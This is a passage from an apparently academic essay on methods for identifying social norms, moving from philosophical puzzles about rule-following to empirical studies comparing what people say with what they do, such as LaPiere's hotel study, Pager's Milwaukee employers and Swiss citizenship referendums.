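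Words also leave open which rule the speaker has in mind. "We eat fish on Fridays" could express Rule A, or Rule B if the speaker was not thinking about Christmas. The investigator can ask what she meant, but somebody then has to interpret her answer to apply it to new cases. Wittgenstein pointed out that if people needed a further rule to interpret each rule, they could never begin to follow one. At some point they just act, without consulting another rule. A couple of questions about feast days would be enough for most purposes, but no finite list of questions covers every case.

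Quine describes a further problem, which he calls an "oddly warped circle". The philosopher Arne Næss used questionnaires to find out which expressions laypeople considered synonymous. Quine argued that even uniform answers might show either that people agree about which expressions are synonymous or only that they use the word "synonymous" in the same way. Similarly, if an investigator asks villagers whether they "accept a norm" about covering their heads, uniform answers may show that they agree about covering their heads or only that they use the word "norm" in the same way. If she is unsure what accepting a norm involves, asking them will not settle it.

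### Would a complete record of reactions settle it?

One might object that the investigator just has too little data. A lump of sugar is soluble even if it never gets wet, because it would dissolve in water. Similarly, if she knew how every member of the family would act and react in every possible situation, there might be nothing left to find out about the norms they accept.

The objection is most convincing on Hart's and Gibbard's accounts. Hart came to treat acceptance as a standing disposition. The complete record would include what people say about a rule in private, which would expose the reluctant parents in the village. For Gibbard, readiness to avow a norm in free discussion is also a disposition. He further requires the avowal to come partly from an effort to be consistent. This is a claim about the avowal's cause, but the effort would probably show in the person's answers to other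 questions.

On Bicchieri's account, the record would reveal people's conditional preferences, because it would include what they would do if others behaved differently. It would also reveal their expectations if having a belief is just being disposed to act and speak in certain ways, which philosophers of mind disagree about.

The objection fails on the accounts given by Brennan and colleagues and by Dietrich and Spiekermann, because on both, whether a group has a norm depends partly on history that a record of its present dispositions leaves out. On the first morning, the group that dreamed its expectations could have exactly the same dispositions as a group that talked the matter over the night before, but on both accounts only the group that talked has a norm.

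Boghossian clearly states Kripke's two objections to identifying a rule with dispositions. The first is that a person's dispositions are finite, while a rule such as addition covers infinitely many cases. This matters less for a norm about Friday dinners, since a family that lasts fifty years has only about 2,600 Fridays. The second is that a disposition implies at most what someone *will* do, not what she *should* do, and people are disposed to make mistakes. Suppose the grandmother would say nothing about bacon baked into a pie. Her norm may allow it, or she may fail to notice it, and her silence doesn't show which. It would help to know whether she would be upset if someone told her afterwards. Hattiangadi concludes that the dispositional theory is worth reconsidering.

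In any case, an investigator has to infer people's dispositions from a limited number of things they have said and done, so her evidence does not entail her conclusion.

### Norms and falling stones

A different critic might accept all this but say that it is true of every science, since no number of observed falling stones entails the law of gravity. Martin and Smith (1974) report that Quine traced the indeterminacy of translation to the guesswork in moving from observation to theory, and thought that it can affect all kinds of theory. Laudan (1990), in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, argues against thinkers who infer from such points that scientific method does little to narrow the choice between theories.

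The critic is right that the gap is general, but claims about norms are not hopeless, and some rules that fit the record are better supported than others. Norms also differ from the law of gravity in a way that affects how to investigate them. The law of gravity only describes what stones do, so if a stone rose into the air, physicists would have to find what was pushing it or revise the law. When the father eats a bacon roll because he is hungry, nobody has to revise the norm or look for an unusual disturbance. Conduct can therefore test a claim about a norm only together with assumptions about what people want, believe and can do, and seeing what happens after a breach often helps more.

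### Ruling out the odd rules

Hardly anyone would take Rule C seriously. One possible reason is the *principle of charity*, associated with the philosopher Donald Davidson, which tells interpreters to assume that other people are mostly reasonable. Hattiangadi explains that interpreters then apply their own standards to others, and that an anthropologist has to use some standards because behaviour alone fits many different norms. Charity counts against Rule C, but it is a poor guide where the norms of two groups differ. An investigator whose family always had roast goose at Christmas may find Rule B obvious, and one with stricter parents may find Rule A obvious.

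Another reason is that people naturally group Fridays with Fridays, not with "Fridays up to 18 December". The philosopher Ruth Millikan gave a biological version of this reply to Kripke, and Pelland defends her version. Male hoverflies chase whatever looks like a female. One could invent a "quoverfly" rule that matches this one for all past chases and differs later, but the part that differs would not explain how chasing helped their ancestors to reproduce. Likewise, the pork clause in Rule C explains none of the twenty dinners.

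This is a good reason to set Rule C aside, but it does not prove the rule false. The feast-day exception in Rule B explains none of the twenty dinners either, and Rule B may well be the family's rule. The evidence for the exception comes from what Catholics have taught and practised. Quine saw a similar limit in discussing grammar. Simplicity excludes hopelessly complicated rivals, but some rivals may be about equally manageable. The investigator cannot use charity or natural similarity to determine whether the family has a norm at all or just likes fish.

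### What it means to call something a clue

*Abduction* is inference to the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who named it, described it roughly like this. Someone observes a surprising fact. The fact would be unsurprising if a certain hypothesis were true, so there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true.

Suppose the grandmother happily eats pork on Thursday, then scolds the father for serving it on Friday. A norm about Fridays would explain this. If she were worried about the father's cholesterol, she would probably have complained on Thursday too. If she were in a bad temper, she would probably have found fault with other things as well. The norm is the best explanation so far, but the scolding does not entail it, just as a wet street does not entail that it has rained. If the investigator has overlooked the true explanation,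 the best of the ones considered will be false.

To call a piece of evidence a *clue* that people accept a norm is to claim that the evidence is more probable if they accept it than if they do not:

P(evidence | norm accepted) > P(evidence | norm not accepted)

A clue raises the probability that people accept the norm, but it may raise it only slightly and leave it low. To calculate the increase, we also have to consider how probable it was, before we had the clue, that people accept the norm.

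Whether something is a clue depends on what else the investigator knows. If she knows that the only shop in town sells nothing but fish on Fridays, a fish dinner is almost no evidence of the norm, because it is about equally probable with or without it. The twenty dinners also don't help her choose between Rules A, B and C, because a family that always followed its rule would have eaten fish on all twenty Fridays under any of them.

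The definition also implies that if a fish dinner is a clue for the norm, a dinner without fish is a clue against it. An investigator who counts every fish dinner in the norm's favour must therefore count a pork dinner against it, although a breach does not refute the norm. But if the father then hides the pork when the grandmother comes in, or apologises to her, that may outweigh the breach and make the whole episode a clue for the norm.

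Passerini Glazel considers a rebuke a better clue to a norm than conformity, but even a rebuke can mislead, because people sometimes react to the breach of a norm that does not exist. Some are mistaken about which norms are in force. Others do it deliberately. Human rights campaigners, for example, condemn violations of rights that a legal system does not yet recognise, hoping that it will. Their rebukes may therefore be evidence of a norm they would like the group to accept rather than one it already accepts.

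### How this differs from Hume's gap

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morals move from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be the case without explaining how. This problem is easy to confuse with the difficulty of inferring norms from behaviour, because an argument can run into both:

1. This family has eaten fish on twenty Fridays.
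2. This family accepts a norm of eating fish on Fridays.
3. This family ought to eat fish on Fridays.

Statements 1 and 2 are both about what is the case. Statement 1 does not entail statement 2, but more evidence can make statement 2 almost certain. Hume's gap lies between statements 2 and 3, and more evidence about the family would not narrow it. Inferring statement 3 requires a premise about what people ought to do, for example that they ought to keep the customs of their church. Passerini Glazel therefore suspends judgement about whether the norms he discusses are good, and even about whether people are right to defend them.

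A sentence containing "ought" may only report a norm, like the one in the anthropologist's notebook, so "ought" can appear on either side of Hume's gap. Kripke's "should" can also be read as reporting a norm when we say that the woman should answer 125 if she means addition by "plus".

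## Asking people what their norms are

An investigator can ask people which norms they accept. She can let them talk about right and wrong in their own words, give them a fixed question with a choice of answers, or pay them according to how they answer. The more she controls the exchange, the more easily she can compare different people's answers, but the less likely she is to hear about a norm she had not thought of.

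### Letting people talk

The philosopher John Ladd relied almost entirely on what people said in *The Structure of a Moral Code* (1957), his study of the Navajo of the American Southwest. He interviewed a handful of people, chiefly an elder named Bidaga, about what a person should do and why. He then tried to reconstruct a moral code that accounted for their answers, and he printed his field notes in full so that readers could check his reconstruction.

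Ladd thought that a moral code consists of prescriptions and the grounds people give for them, and conduct shows neither. A man may refrain from stealing only because he has never had the chance, and a man who steals may still think theft wrong. Edwards (1985), in *Rationality, Culture, and the Construction of "Ethical Discourse"*, reports that Ladd also believed every cultural group engages in ethical discourse, so his method of studying what people say doesn't depend on a written law or scripture.

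He described Navajo ethics as egoistic because his informants generally justified a prescription by what would happen to the person who ignored it. They held, for example, that a man should not steal because thieves get into trouble.

One objection to Ladd's choice of informants is that they may not have been typical. He looked for people he called "moralists", whom Edwards describes as influential "good talkers" whose opinions the whole community respects. A good talker can explain a code that his neighbours only half remember, but he may also make it more orderly than it is. What Bidaga said is evidence of the norms he was aware of, and it extends to other Navajo only if he spoke for them. There may also have been no single code to find. A researcher who looks for a code that accounts for every answer is likely to produce one, whether or not his informants had one. Csordas (2014), in *Afterword*,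 compares Ladd's book with Richard Brandt's study of Hopi ethics from the same decade, and asks whether it was valid to treat morality in those societies as a cultural system.

The interview may also affect the answers. Heintz (2009), in *Introduction*, discusses the anthropologist Jarrett Zigon's conversations with a Russian about that person's life, and notes that the anthropologist prompts the story and may come across as an audience or even a judge. Bidaga was explaining himself to a visiting philosopher who kept asking why. He may have chosen reasons a stranger could follow, and self-interest takes little background to understand. If so, the egoism Ladd found comes partly from the way Ladd asked.

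Ladd could fairly answer that he set out to describe what his informants thought right, not how they lived. But then his method reveals norm consciousness, and reveals accepted norms only where people live by what they say. Heintz suggests starting fieldwork instead by watching what people accept and reject in their dealings with one another.

### Putting a case to people

In a *dilemma interview*, the researcher tells everyone the same story and asks what the person in it should do, and why. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg used such stories to sort people's moral reasoning into six stages. In Kenya, Edwards used a story about a man named Daniel, whose brother paid for his secondary schooling. Years later the brother has an accident and cannot work, and Daniel's parents tell him to pay for the education of his brother's child. Daniel has a son of the same age and can't afford fees for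 both. His wife says their own son must come first.

In the story, what Daniel owes as a son and brother conflicts with what he owes as a husband and father. People have to deliberate about a conflict like this, and Edwards argues that deliberating makes them conscious of their standards, so an interviewer can ask about them. A general question such as "do you have duties to your brother?" would probably have produced a quick yes.

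The anthropologist Richard Shweder objected that dilemma interviews favour people who can articulate what they think, and miss the tacit knowledge implicit in what people do. Edwards agreed that tacit knowledge matters, but replied that Kenyans of all ages, ethnic groups and walks of life were eager to discuss the dilemmas. One typical comment was "That's a very hard question." Her reply answers the suspicion that only educated Westerners reflect on such things, but not Shweder's main point, since people can talk willingly and at length about Daniel and still leave out a norm they have never noticed.

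Kohlberg's scores are also less useful than the answers behind them for learning which norms people accept. The scores measure how people reason, so a woman who tells Daniel to pay for his nephew and a man who tells him to pay for his son can be placed at the same stage.

### Fixed questions

A survey can reach thousands of people with a question like "Should families avoid meat on Fridays?", but "should" has several meanings. *Diagnosing Norms* points out that someone may disapprove of smoking because it damages the smoker's health, or because they think it shows bad character, as many people once thought when women smoked. A parishioner with high cholesterol might agree that families should eat less pork, and a careless survey would count her as supporting the Friday norm.

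Yes-or-no questions also hide differences of degree. In the *return potential model*, which Jackson introduced in 1965, the investigator asks how much people would approve of each act in a range and plots the answers as a curve. Bicchieri gives the example of a man with ten dollars who passes a beggar. He thinks his friends would call him selfish if he gave less than four dollars, call him foolish if he gave more than seven, and approve most if he gave six. If the investigator draws a curve for each friend, she can also see how far they agree. Asking only whether one should give to beggars would not have revealed the upper limit.

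Another problem is that people can take a question about a norm as a question about their own opinion, about what others do, or about what others think right. Bicchieri therefore asks about these separately. For the Friday norm, the questions might be:

| Question | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Do you think it is wrong to eat meat on Fridays? | Personal belief |
| Out of ten families in this parish, how many avoid meat on Fridays? | Empirical expectation |
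| Out of ten families in this parish, how many would say that it is wrong to eat it? | Normative expectation |

A parishioner who answers "no, nine, nine" is, as she sees it, in the same position as the reluctant parents in the village, while one who answers "yes, two, two" sounds more like the grandmother. A single question about Fridays could not distinguish these two women from their neighbours.

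The last two questions have correct answers, so the investigator can pay people for accurate guesses. In experiments from 2009 onwards, Bicchieri and the economist Erte Xiao asked some participants for their own opinions and paid others for predicting them. But nobody can check whether people report their own opinions truthfully, and if they adjust their answers to look good, the investigator will be paying others to predict the adjusted answers.

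### Paying people to give the same answer

In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), the economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber described an act and had participants rate how socially appropriate it was on a four-point scale. Participants earned money if their rating matched the one that others in the session gave most often, so they had reason to predict the most common rating rather than give their private opinion.

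Suppose ten parishioners rate the act of serving pork to guests on a Friday, and a match pays $5.

| Rating | Score | Parishioners who choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Very inappropriate | −1 | 2 |
| Somewhat inappropriate | −1/3 | 5 |
| Somewhat appropriate | +1/3 | 2 |
| Very appropriate | +1 | 1 |

"Somewhat inappropriate" is the most common rating, so the five people who chose it get $5 each and the others get nothing. The average score is (−2 − 5/3 + 2/3 + 1) ÷ 10 = −0.2, which the investigator reads as mild disapproval.

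One of the five, Rosa, sees nothing wrong with pork on a Friday. But she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that "somewhat inappropriate" will be the most common rating, and only a 5 percent chance that "very appropriate" will be. Answering "somewhat inappropriate" would earn her $3.00 on average, and "very appropriate" only $0.25, so she answers "somewhat inappropriate". The game pays her to report what she thinks the others will say, and she has no reason to make herself look more pious or more liberal than she is.

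Participants could match one another without thinking about norms, for example by all choosing the first option on the list. In *The Coordinating Power of Social Norms* (2022), Francesco Fallucchi and Daniele Nosenzo tested this with more than 3,000 participants by adding other conspicuous answers they could coordinate on. The method still worked well, especially where people had clear expectations about what was appropriate. It is presumably least reliable where the norm is vague, which is where investigators most need help.

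The game also can't show that a group is mistaken about what its own members think is right. The reluctant parents in the village would all rate leniency as inappropriate, and they would be paid because their ratings matched. A researcher would also need to ask them what they themselves think is right.

### Honest answers that still disagree

It is tempting to take any gap between people's own views and their reports of the group's view as a sign of fear or pretence. Lin (2026), in *Perceived Social Norms and Information Disclosure*, shows mathematically how a gap can arise when everybody is honest and reasons well. In the model, people share a rough prior idea of what is appropriate, and each also has a private impression, which might come from memory, experience or gut feeling. Each person combines the two:

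personal view = (1 − w) × shared prior + w × private impression

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and is larger when private impressions are more precise or the shared prior is vaguer. To estimate what others think, the person reasons that they too will have combined the prior with impressions of their own, which she can't see. Her best guess is:

perceived norm = (1 − w) × shared prior + w × personal view

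The prior therefore enters Rosa's estimate of others' views twice. Suppose people are deciding what share of a windfall one should give to a stranger. The shared prior is 50 percent, Rosa's impression is 20 percent, and w is one half. She then favours 35 percent herself but reports that others favour 42.5 percent. If everyone has the same impression as Rosa, they all favour 35 percent and all overestimate what the others favour.

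The model assumes that people update their beliefs like good statisticians. But Lin cites an experiment by Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2022) in which people's beliefs about others' beliefs did lie closer to the prior, on average, than their own beliefs did. The model implies that when a group's views are changing, members' reports of its norm may lag behind their own views, because people keep giving weight to what everyone used to think.

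### Sensitive subjects

A *list experiment* lets people reveal an opinion without telling anyone that they hold it. The investigator randomly divides respondents into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and the other sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I think parents should never hit their children." Everyone reports only *how many* of the statements are true of them. If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.3, the difference of 0.4 suggests that 40 percent of respondents hold the sensitive opinion.

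This method protects privacy but gives a less precise estimate than a direct question. With 1,000 respondents in two equal groups and a typical spread in the counts, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, compared with about 3 if the same 1,000 people were asked directly. The method also cannot identify which people hold the opinion, and it fails to protect someone for whom all five statements are true, since answering "five" reveals her opinion. A respondent who anticipates this may answer "four" instead.

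Mhairi Gibson and colleagues used such a list in *Indirect Questioning Method Reveals Hidden Support for Female Genital Cutting in South Central Ethiopia* (2018), and found more support than people admitted to when asked directly. *Diagnosing Norms* reports that in Ethiopia in 2005, 74.3 percent of women had undergone cutting and 31.4 percent supported it. Some of that gap may come from women who hid their support because they expected the interviewer to disapprove. The same could be true of Sudan, where Bicchieri's explanations take the women's stated opposition at face value. People can also conceal opposition, as the reluctant parents in the village do from their neighbours. An investigator therefore needs to know whom her respondents are trying to please before she can guess which way their answers are biased.

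### Principles people apply but cannot state

None of these precautions help if people don't know which norms they follow. Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser tested how far people can state the principles behind their own judgments in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (2006). They gave volunteers on a website pairs of stories about someone who harms one person while saving others. The stories in a pair differed in a single respect, and each difference corresponded to one of three principles:

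1. Action: harm that someone causes by acting is worse than harm he allows by doing nothing.
2. Contact: harm that involves touching the victim is worse than harm that does not.
3. Intention: harm that someone uses as a means to his goal is worse than harm he foresees as a side effect.

For example, a man might stop a runaway trolley by diverting it into a bystander whose body will block it, or into a heavy object with a bystander in front of it. The bystander dies in both cases, but the man's plan depends on the bystander being there only in the first.

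People's ratings generally followed all three principles. When someone rated two stories in a pair differently, the experimenters asked why. They counted an answer as sufficient if it mentioned a difference between the stories that could account for the ratings. For the action principle, 81 percent gave a sufficient answer, compared with 60 percent for contact and only 32 percent for intention. Many of the others said they couldn't explain their judgment, or gave a reason that applied equally to both stories.

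John Mikhail is a legal scholar who compares moral knowledge to knowledge of grammar. In *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011), he distinguishes the *operative* principles at work in a person's judgments from the *express* principles she states when she describes or justifies them. For most of these volunteers, the intention principle was operative but not express. An investigator who asked them to list their principles would have missed it, but could have found it by asking them to judge pairs of cases.

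The claim that a principle is operative is still a hypothesis. A principle can fit people's judgments without guiding them, as with Quine's schoolboys. Some volunteers may have rated the trolley stories differently because they imagined that the bystander in front of the object had a better chance of jumping clear. Such explanations become less plausible the more contrasts the principle predicts.

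People also do not always accept their operative principles. Some volunteers recognised that physical contact had made the difference to their ratings, but were reluctant to say it should. Gibbard would say they were in the grip of a norm against harmful contact. To find out whether people accept a principle, the investigator would have to show it to them and ask whether they stand by it.

### Judgments without reasons

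Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy went further in *Moral Dumbfounding* (2000), a well-known study of about thirty American students that never appeared in a journal. In one of their stories, Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister, decide to have sex once, in secret. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, and feel closer afterwards. About one in five students thought this was all right. An interviewer then challenged the others' reasons. He pointed out the contraception to students who mentioned birth defects, and reminded those who mentioned emotional damage that there was none. Many students dropped one reason after another but still said it was wrong, sometimes adding that they couldn't explain why. Haidt took this *dumbfounding* as evidence that people usually reach moral judgments by intuition and find reasons for them afterwards.

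Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman disputed this in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015). They asked participants whether they believed that the siblings would come to no harm, and many did not. That doubt is a good reason to disapprove, even if an interviewer keeps telling the participant not to use it. Other participants held that incest is wrong in itself, which is also a reason. Once Royzman and his colleagues had set aside everyone with either reason, hardly anyone remained who could be called dumbfounded.

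Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in *Reasons or Rationalizations* (2020) that ticking a box next to a reason does not show that the reason produced the judgment. They found that few people who endorsed a principle about harm both stated it without help and applied it consistently to other cases. So Royzman's group probably counted too many reasons, while Haidt's interviewer ruled out too many.

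An investigator of norms can leave much of this dispute open. The students who ran out of arguments could still state a norm clearly ("it's wrong for a brother and sister to have sex"), and nothing suggests that they were insincere. The dispute matters more for a method like Ladd's, which reconstructs a code partly from people's justifications. If people supply reasons on demand that play no part in their judgments, a philosopher who keeps asking "why?" will record a theory that his informants are making up as they go along.

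### When a whole group is wrong about itself

People can know their own norms and still misreport their group's. *Diagnosing Norms* describes how this error, called pluralistic ignorance, arises. People see what others do but not what others think, and they keep quiet about their own doubts for fear of ridicule or exclusion. Each person knows she is conforming because of social pressure but assumes the others act from conviction.

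Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott measured such a mistake, and then corrected it, in *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020). In Saudi Arabia, husbands typically had the final word on whether their wives took a job. The researchers gathered 500 young married men in Riyadh in sessions of about thirty, grouped by the part of the city they came from. Each man privately stated whether he thought women should be free to work outside the home, then guessed how many others in the room agreed, with a prize for the most accurate guess. While 87 percent of the men agreed, the average guess was 63 percent, and nearly three quarters of the men guessed too low.

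Little of the gap probably comes from men giving liberal answers to please the researchers, because a list experiment found a similar level of support. Lin's model offers a partial explanation, since men who share a memory of a more conservative consensus would underestimate how far others have moved away from it.

The researchers then told a random half of the men how many in their session had actually agreed. Afterwards every man chose between an online gift card worth about $5 and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with employers. Of the men who had heard the true figure, 32 percent chose the service, compared with 23 percent of the others. Three to five months later, 16 percent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home and 6 percent had been to an interview, compared with 6 percent and 1 percent of the other wives. Slightly more of the informed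 men's wives had such a job, but the difference could have been due to chance.

The researchers chose at random whom to inform, so the information very probably caused the change. This is good evidence that the men's beliefs about one another had been holding some of them back. The 87 percent is harder to interpret, because a man can agree that women in general should be free to work and still not want his own wife to. Most of the informed men still took the gift card.

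Bicchieri is cautious about how much such corrections can do. Telling students that their classmates drink less than they suppose can reduce drinking, because it changes what they expect others to do. A social norm also rests on normative expectations, so people will abandon one only if they believe that the figures are accurate and that the others are ready to change too. The Saudi men could sign up without their neighbours finding out, so they risked little by trusting the figure. A mother in the village who stopped hitting her child in front of the neighbours would risk more.

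## Testing what people say against what they do

An investigator can check what the father says about Fridays by observing a Friday dinner. Social scientists have similarly compared what hotel keepers, employers, professors and voters say with what they do. When the two differ, people's statements predict their conduct poorly, but people may still accept the norm they stated and break it, or they may not accept it at all. Researchers who measure such gaps often don't investigate which explanation is right.

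### A Chinese couple at the front desk

In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple, at a time when many white Americans were openly hostile to Chinese people. They visited 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places, and only one turned them away. Six months later LaPiere wrote to the proprietors to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 who answered, 118 said they would not.

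The study's main weakness is that the letter and the visit differed in so many ways. Whoever answered the letter may not have been the person at the desk, and about half the proprietors didn't answer. The couple were charming, spoke excellent English and often had a white professor with them. A proprietor who pictured a different sort of guest could honestly have written "no". LaPiere did rule out the possibility that the visit itself had changed people's minds. He also wrote to places the couple had never visited, and the proprietors there gave much the same answers.

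Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that later readers misunderstood LaPiere. He thought of an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, so on his view the visits revealed the proprietors' attitudes and the questionnaire failed to measure them. Textbooks instead present his study as evidence of a gap between attitudes and behaviour. His definition won't work for accepting a norm, because nobody could then act against a norm she accepted.

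LaPiere's figures don't show whether the proprietors accepted a norm against serving Chinese guests. The proprietors may have accepted it and broken it, because turning away a polite couple in person is awkward and loses a sale. Or they may have had no objection to Chinese guests and written "no" because they assumed their white customers would object. It would help to know whether any proprietor apologised to the other guests, or whether people in the trade criticised a hotel that took Chinese customers. Nobody can find out by repeating the study, which *The Seminal Contribution of Richard LaPiere's Attitudes vs Actions (1934) Research Study* (2010) describes as impossible to replicate today. Since 1964 federal law has forbidden American hotels and restaurants to refuse guests because of their race, so a proprietor who wanted to would be unlikely to say so in a letter.

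### Employers in Milwaukee

Between June and December 2001, the sociologist Devah Pager sent pairs of young men to apply for entry-level jobs in Milwaukee. The men in each pair had equal qualifications, but one said he had recently left prison after a drug conviction and the other had no criminal record (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Ex-cons face job barriers*). The following spring, interviewers telephoned employers and asked how likely they would be to hire an applicant with such a conviction. *Consequences of a Criminal Record for Employment Opportunity in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, 2002* (Pager 2005) reports interviews with 177 of these employers.

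In 2005, Pager and Lincoln Quillian compared what employers said in a telephone survey with how they responded to job applications. More than 60 percent of the employers said they were willing to hire a man with a criminal record, but fewer than 20 percent offered an interview to one who applied, according to Princeton University's *Employers not as open to hiring ex-cons as they claim* (2005). Employers who expressed more willingness on the telephone were no more likely to call him back. Employers also expressed equal willingness whether the interviewer described a white offender or a black one, but in the full set of applications, 17 percent called back the white man with a record and only 5 percent called back the black man with a record.

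The comparison exaggerates the gap, because an employer can be willing to hire someone and still prefer another candidate. Only 34 percent of employers called back even the white men without a record, so there was no reason to expect 60 percent to call back the men with one. Comparing each man with his partner is fairer, but the results are still hard to reconcile with what the employers said. A record halved the callbacks for white applicants and cut them from 14 to 5 percent for black applicants.

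The interviewers asked employers what they would probably do, not what an employer ought to do. But many employers will have known of a norm in favour of giving former offenders a chance, because Wisconsin had written one into law. *The mark of a criminal record* explains that employers there may consider a past crime only if it closely relates to the job, as when an embezzler applies to keep the books. Employers therefore had a reason to sound open-minded on the telephone, whatever they thought. The callback figures can't show whether an employer accepted the norm but didn't act on it when a real applicant reported a criminal record, or simply knew which answer was expected.

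### Professors of ethics

*The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011), a draft of a paper published in 2014, compared each professor's stated norms, reported conduct and, on some subjects, actual conduct. Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed 573 American professors, of whom 198 specialised in ethics, 208 in other areas of philosophy and 167 in other subjects. The professors rated acts on a nine-point scale from "very morally bad" to "very morally good", then answered questions about their own behaviour.

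The researchers also sent the professors up to three emails that appeared to come from students. In each group, more than four in five had rated it morally bad not to consistently answer student emails. Those who had rated it bad answered 63 percent of the messages, and the rest answered 61 percent. Among 122 professors who claimed to answer every student email and received all three, only 31 percent answered all three. Some later explained that they had taken "student" to mean a student whose name they recognised.

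The professors reported their voting accurately. Nearly all who said they had voted in the 2008 presidential election had done so, and those with complete records remembered voting in slightly fewer elections than they actually had. But how strongly they approved of voting was only a moderate predictor of how often they voted for the ethicists, and did not predict it for the other professors.

The groups disagreed most about meat. Of the ethicists, 60 percent rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as bad, compared with 45 percent of the other philosophers and 19 percent of the other professors. Yet 37 percent of the ethicists said they had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 33 percent of the other philosophers and 45 percent of the other professors. Still, in all three groups, professors who rated it as bad were less likely to say they had just eaten it. The researchers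 had only self-reports for this behavior, and some professors probably understated how often they ate meat. Of those who claimed to eat it once a week, 21 percent said they had eaten it the evening before, when at most 14 percent would be expected by chance.

Three emails are a small sample of anyone's habits, and 42 percent of the invited professors did not take part. The scale also makes it hard to infer norms, because a person can think an act is somewhat bad without thinking it is forbidden. A professor who rates eating beef as somewhat bad and then orders a steak may not be breaking any norm she accepts.

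The emails are better evidence of a norm that people accept but break. Someone who exaggerates how reliably she replies at least treats replying as a standard she wants to seem to meet. But she may care only about her reputation, or may never have noticed the messages she missed. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *The moral behavior of ethicists and the role of the philosopher*, also discusses the possibility that an ethicist's job is to espouse and defend norms, with no special obligation to live by them. If ethicists see their work this way, what they write about meat is weak evidence of what they accept, just as a barrister's speech is weak evidence of what she believes. Still, if an ethicist argues that *nobody* should eat meat, her claim applies to her too, whatever her job requires.

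### Votes on Swiss citizenship

People's answers sometimes match their conduct closely. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet about each applicant, giving details such as age, education, origin and command of German, and then voted by secret ballot. For *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (2015), Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto recruited 1,979 Swiss citizens from the same municipalities in 2014. They showed them descriptions of invented applicants who varied in the same respects and asked whom they would accept.

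In the real referendums, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to fail than similar applicants from the Netherlands. When respondents saw two invented applicants side by side in a table, their answers showed almost exactly the same penalty. Across all 21 effects the researchers compared, the estimates from this design differed from the real ones by 2 percentage points on average and 9 at most.

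The same answers were much too generous overall, implying that voters would reject 21 percent of the real applicants when they had rejected 37 percent. The wording and layout also made a large difference. Some respondents read about one applicant at a time in a short paragraph, the format closest to the leaflets, and their answers showed no clear effect of origin. In that group, 72 percent accepted every applicant, compared with 56 percent of those who saw the side-by-side table. Hainmueller and his colleagues suspect that comparing two people made respondents pay attention. Their similar survey of students and staff at a university in Zurich showed no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants.

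The study compares a group of voters with a group of respondents surveyed more than ten years later, so it cannot show that any individual would vote the way they answered. A close match between the two groups also does not show which norms the voters accept. The Swiss constitution forbids discrimination by origin. Someone who disfavors Turkish applicants in both the survey and the ballot may reject that norm, or may accept it but break it in private both times.

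### What makes a good match

The Swiss researchers asked about the same decision that voters had faced, while LaPiere asked about a whole race when the proprietors had dealt with one couple. People's attitudes to a specific act predict it better than their general attitudes do, as EBSCO's *Attitude-behavior consistency* notes. In a study published in 1979, the psychologists Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard asked 244 women about their attitudes and found out two years later whether they had used the contraceptive pill. Attitudes to birth control in general correlated with using the pill at only 0.08, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. For attitudes to using the pill *in the next two years*, the correlation was 0.57.

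Answers are also likely to match actions more closely if the same person answers and acts, if acting is no more burdensome for her than answering, and if both are equally private.

| Comparison | Same act? | Same people? | Same cost? | Same privacy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaPiere's proprietors | No: a race, then one couple | Same business, perhaps different staff | No: refusing in person is awkward and loses a sale | No: a letter, then a public desk |
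| Milwaukee employers | Roughly: willingness to hire, then a callback | Same business, perhaps different staff | No: hiring carries risks | No: an interviewer hears the answer, but nobody sees a form go in the bin |
| Professors' emails | Roughly: a general habit, then three messages | Yes | No: replying takes time | Roughly |
| Swiss votes | Yes | No, but the same population | No: only a real vote creates a citizen | Yes |

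Studying the same people's answers and behavior was neither necessary nor sufficient for the two to match. The professors' answers about email predicted little about their own replies, while the Swiss respondents' answers closely matched the pattern in other people's votes. Such a match is enough to support a claim about a population, provided that researchers sample the right one, as the Zurich students show. The Swiss respondents may have been so generous because it is easy to accept a hypothetical applicant.

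There are hundreds of such studies, and their results vary widely. Kraus (1995), in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, combined 88 of them and found an average correlation of 0.38 between attitudes and later behaviour, which means that attitudes accounted for about 14 percent (0.38 squared) of the variation in behaviour. The correlation was higher for attitudes that people were certain of and that came from direct experience. Glasman and Albarracín (2006), in *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior*, likewise found that attitudes predicted behaviour better when they were stable and easy to recall. So an innkeeper who had often put up Chinese guests would probably have answered LaPiere's letter more accurately than one who had to imagine doing so.

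Beliefs correlate with behaviour more weakly than attitudes do. In *Understanding Belief-Behavior Correspondence*, Granados Samayoa and Albarracín (2025) cite a synthesis of earlier meta-analyses in which the average correlation between beliefs and behaviour was 0.17, so beliefs accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in behaviour. The correlation was 0.11 for health and 0.07 for the environment. In a reply to commentators, *Beliefs and Belief to Behavior Inferences* (2025), they add that their conclusions do not substantively change if they leave out the research on mindsets and school achievement, which one commentary had questioned.

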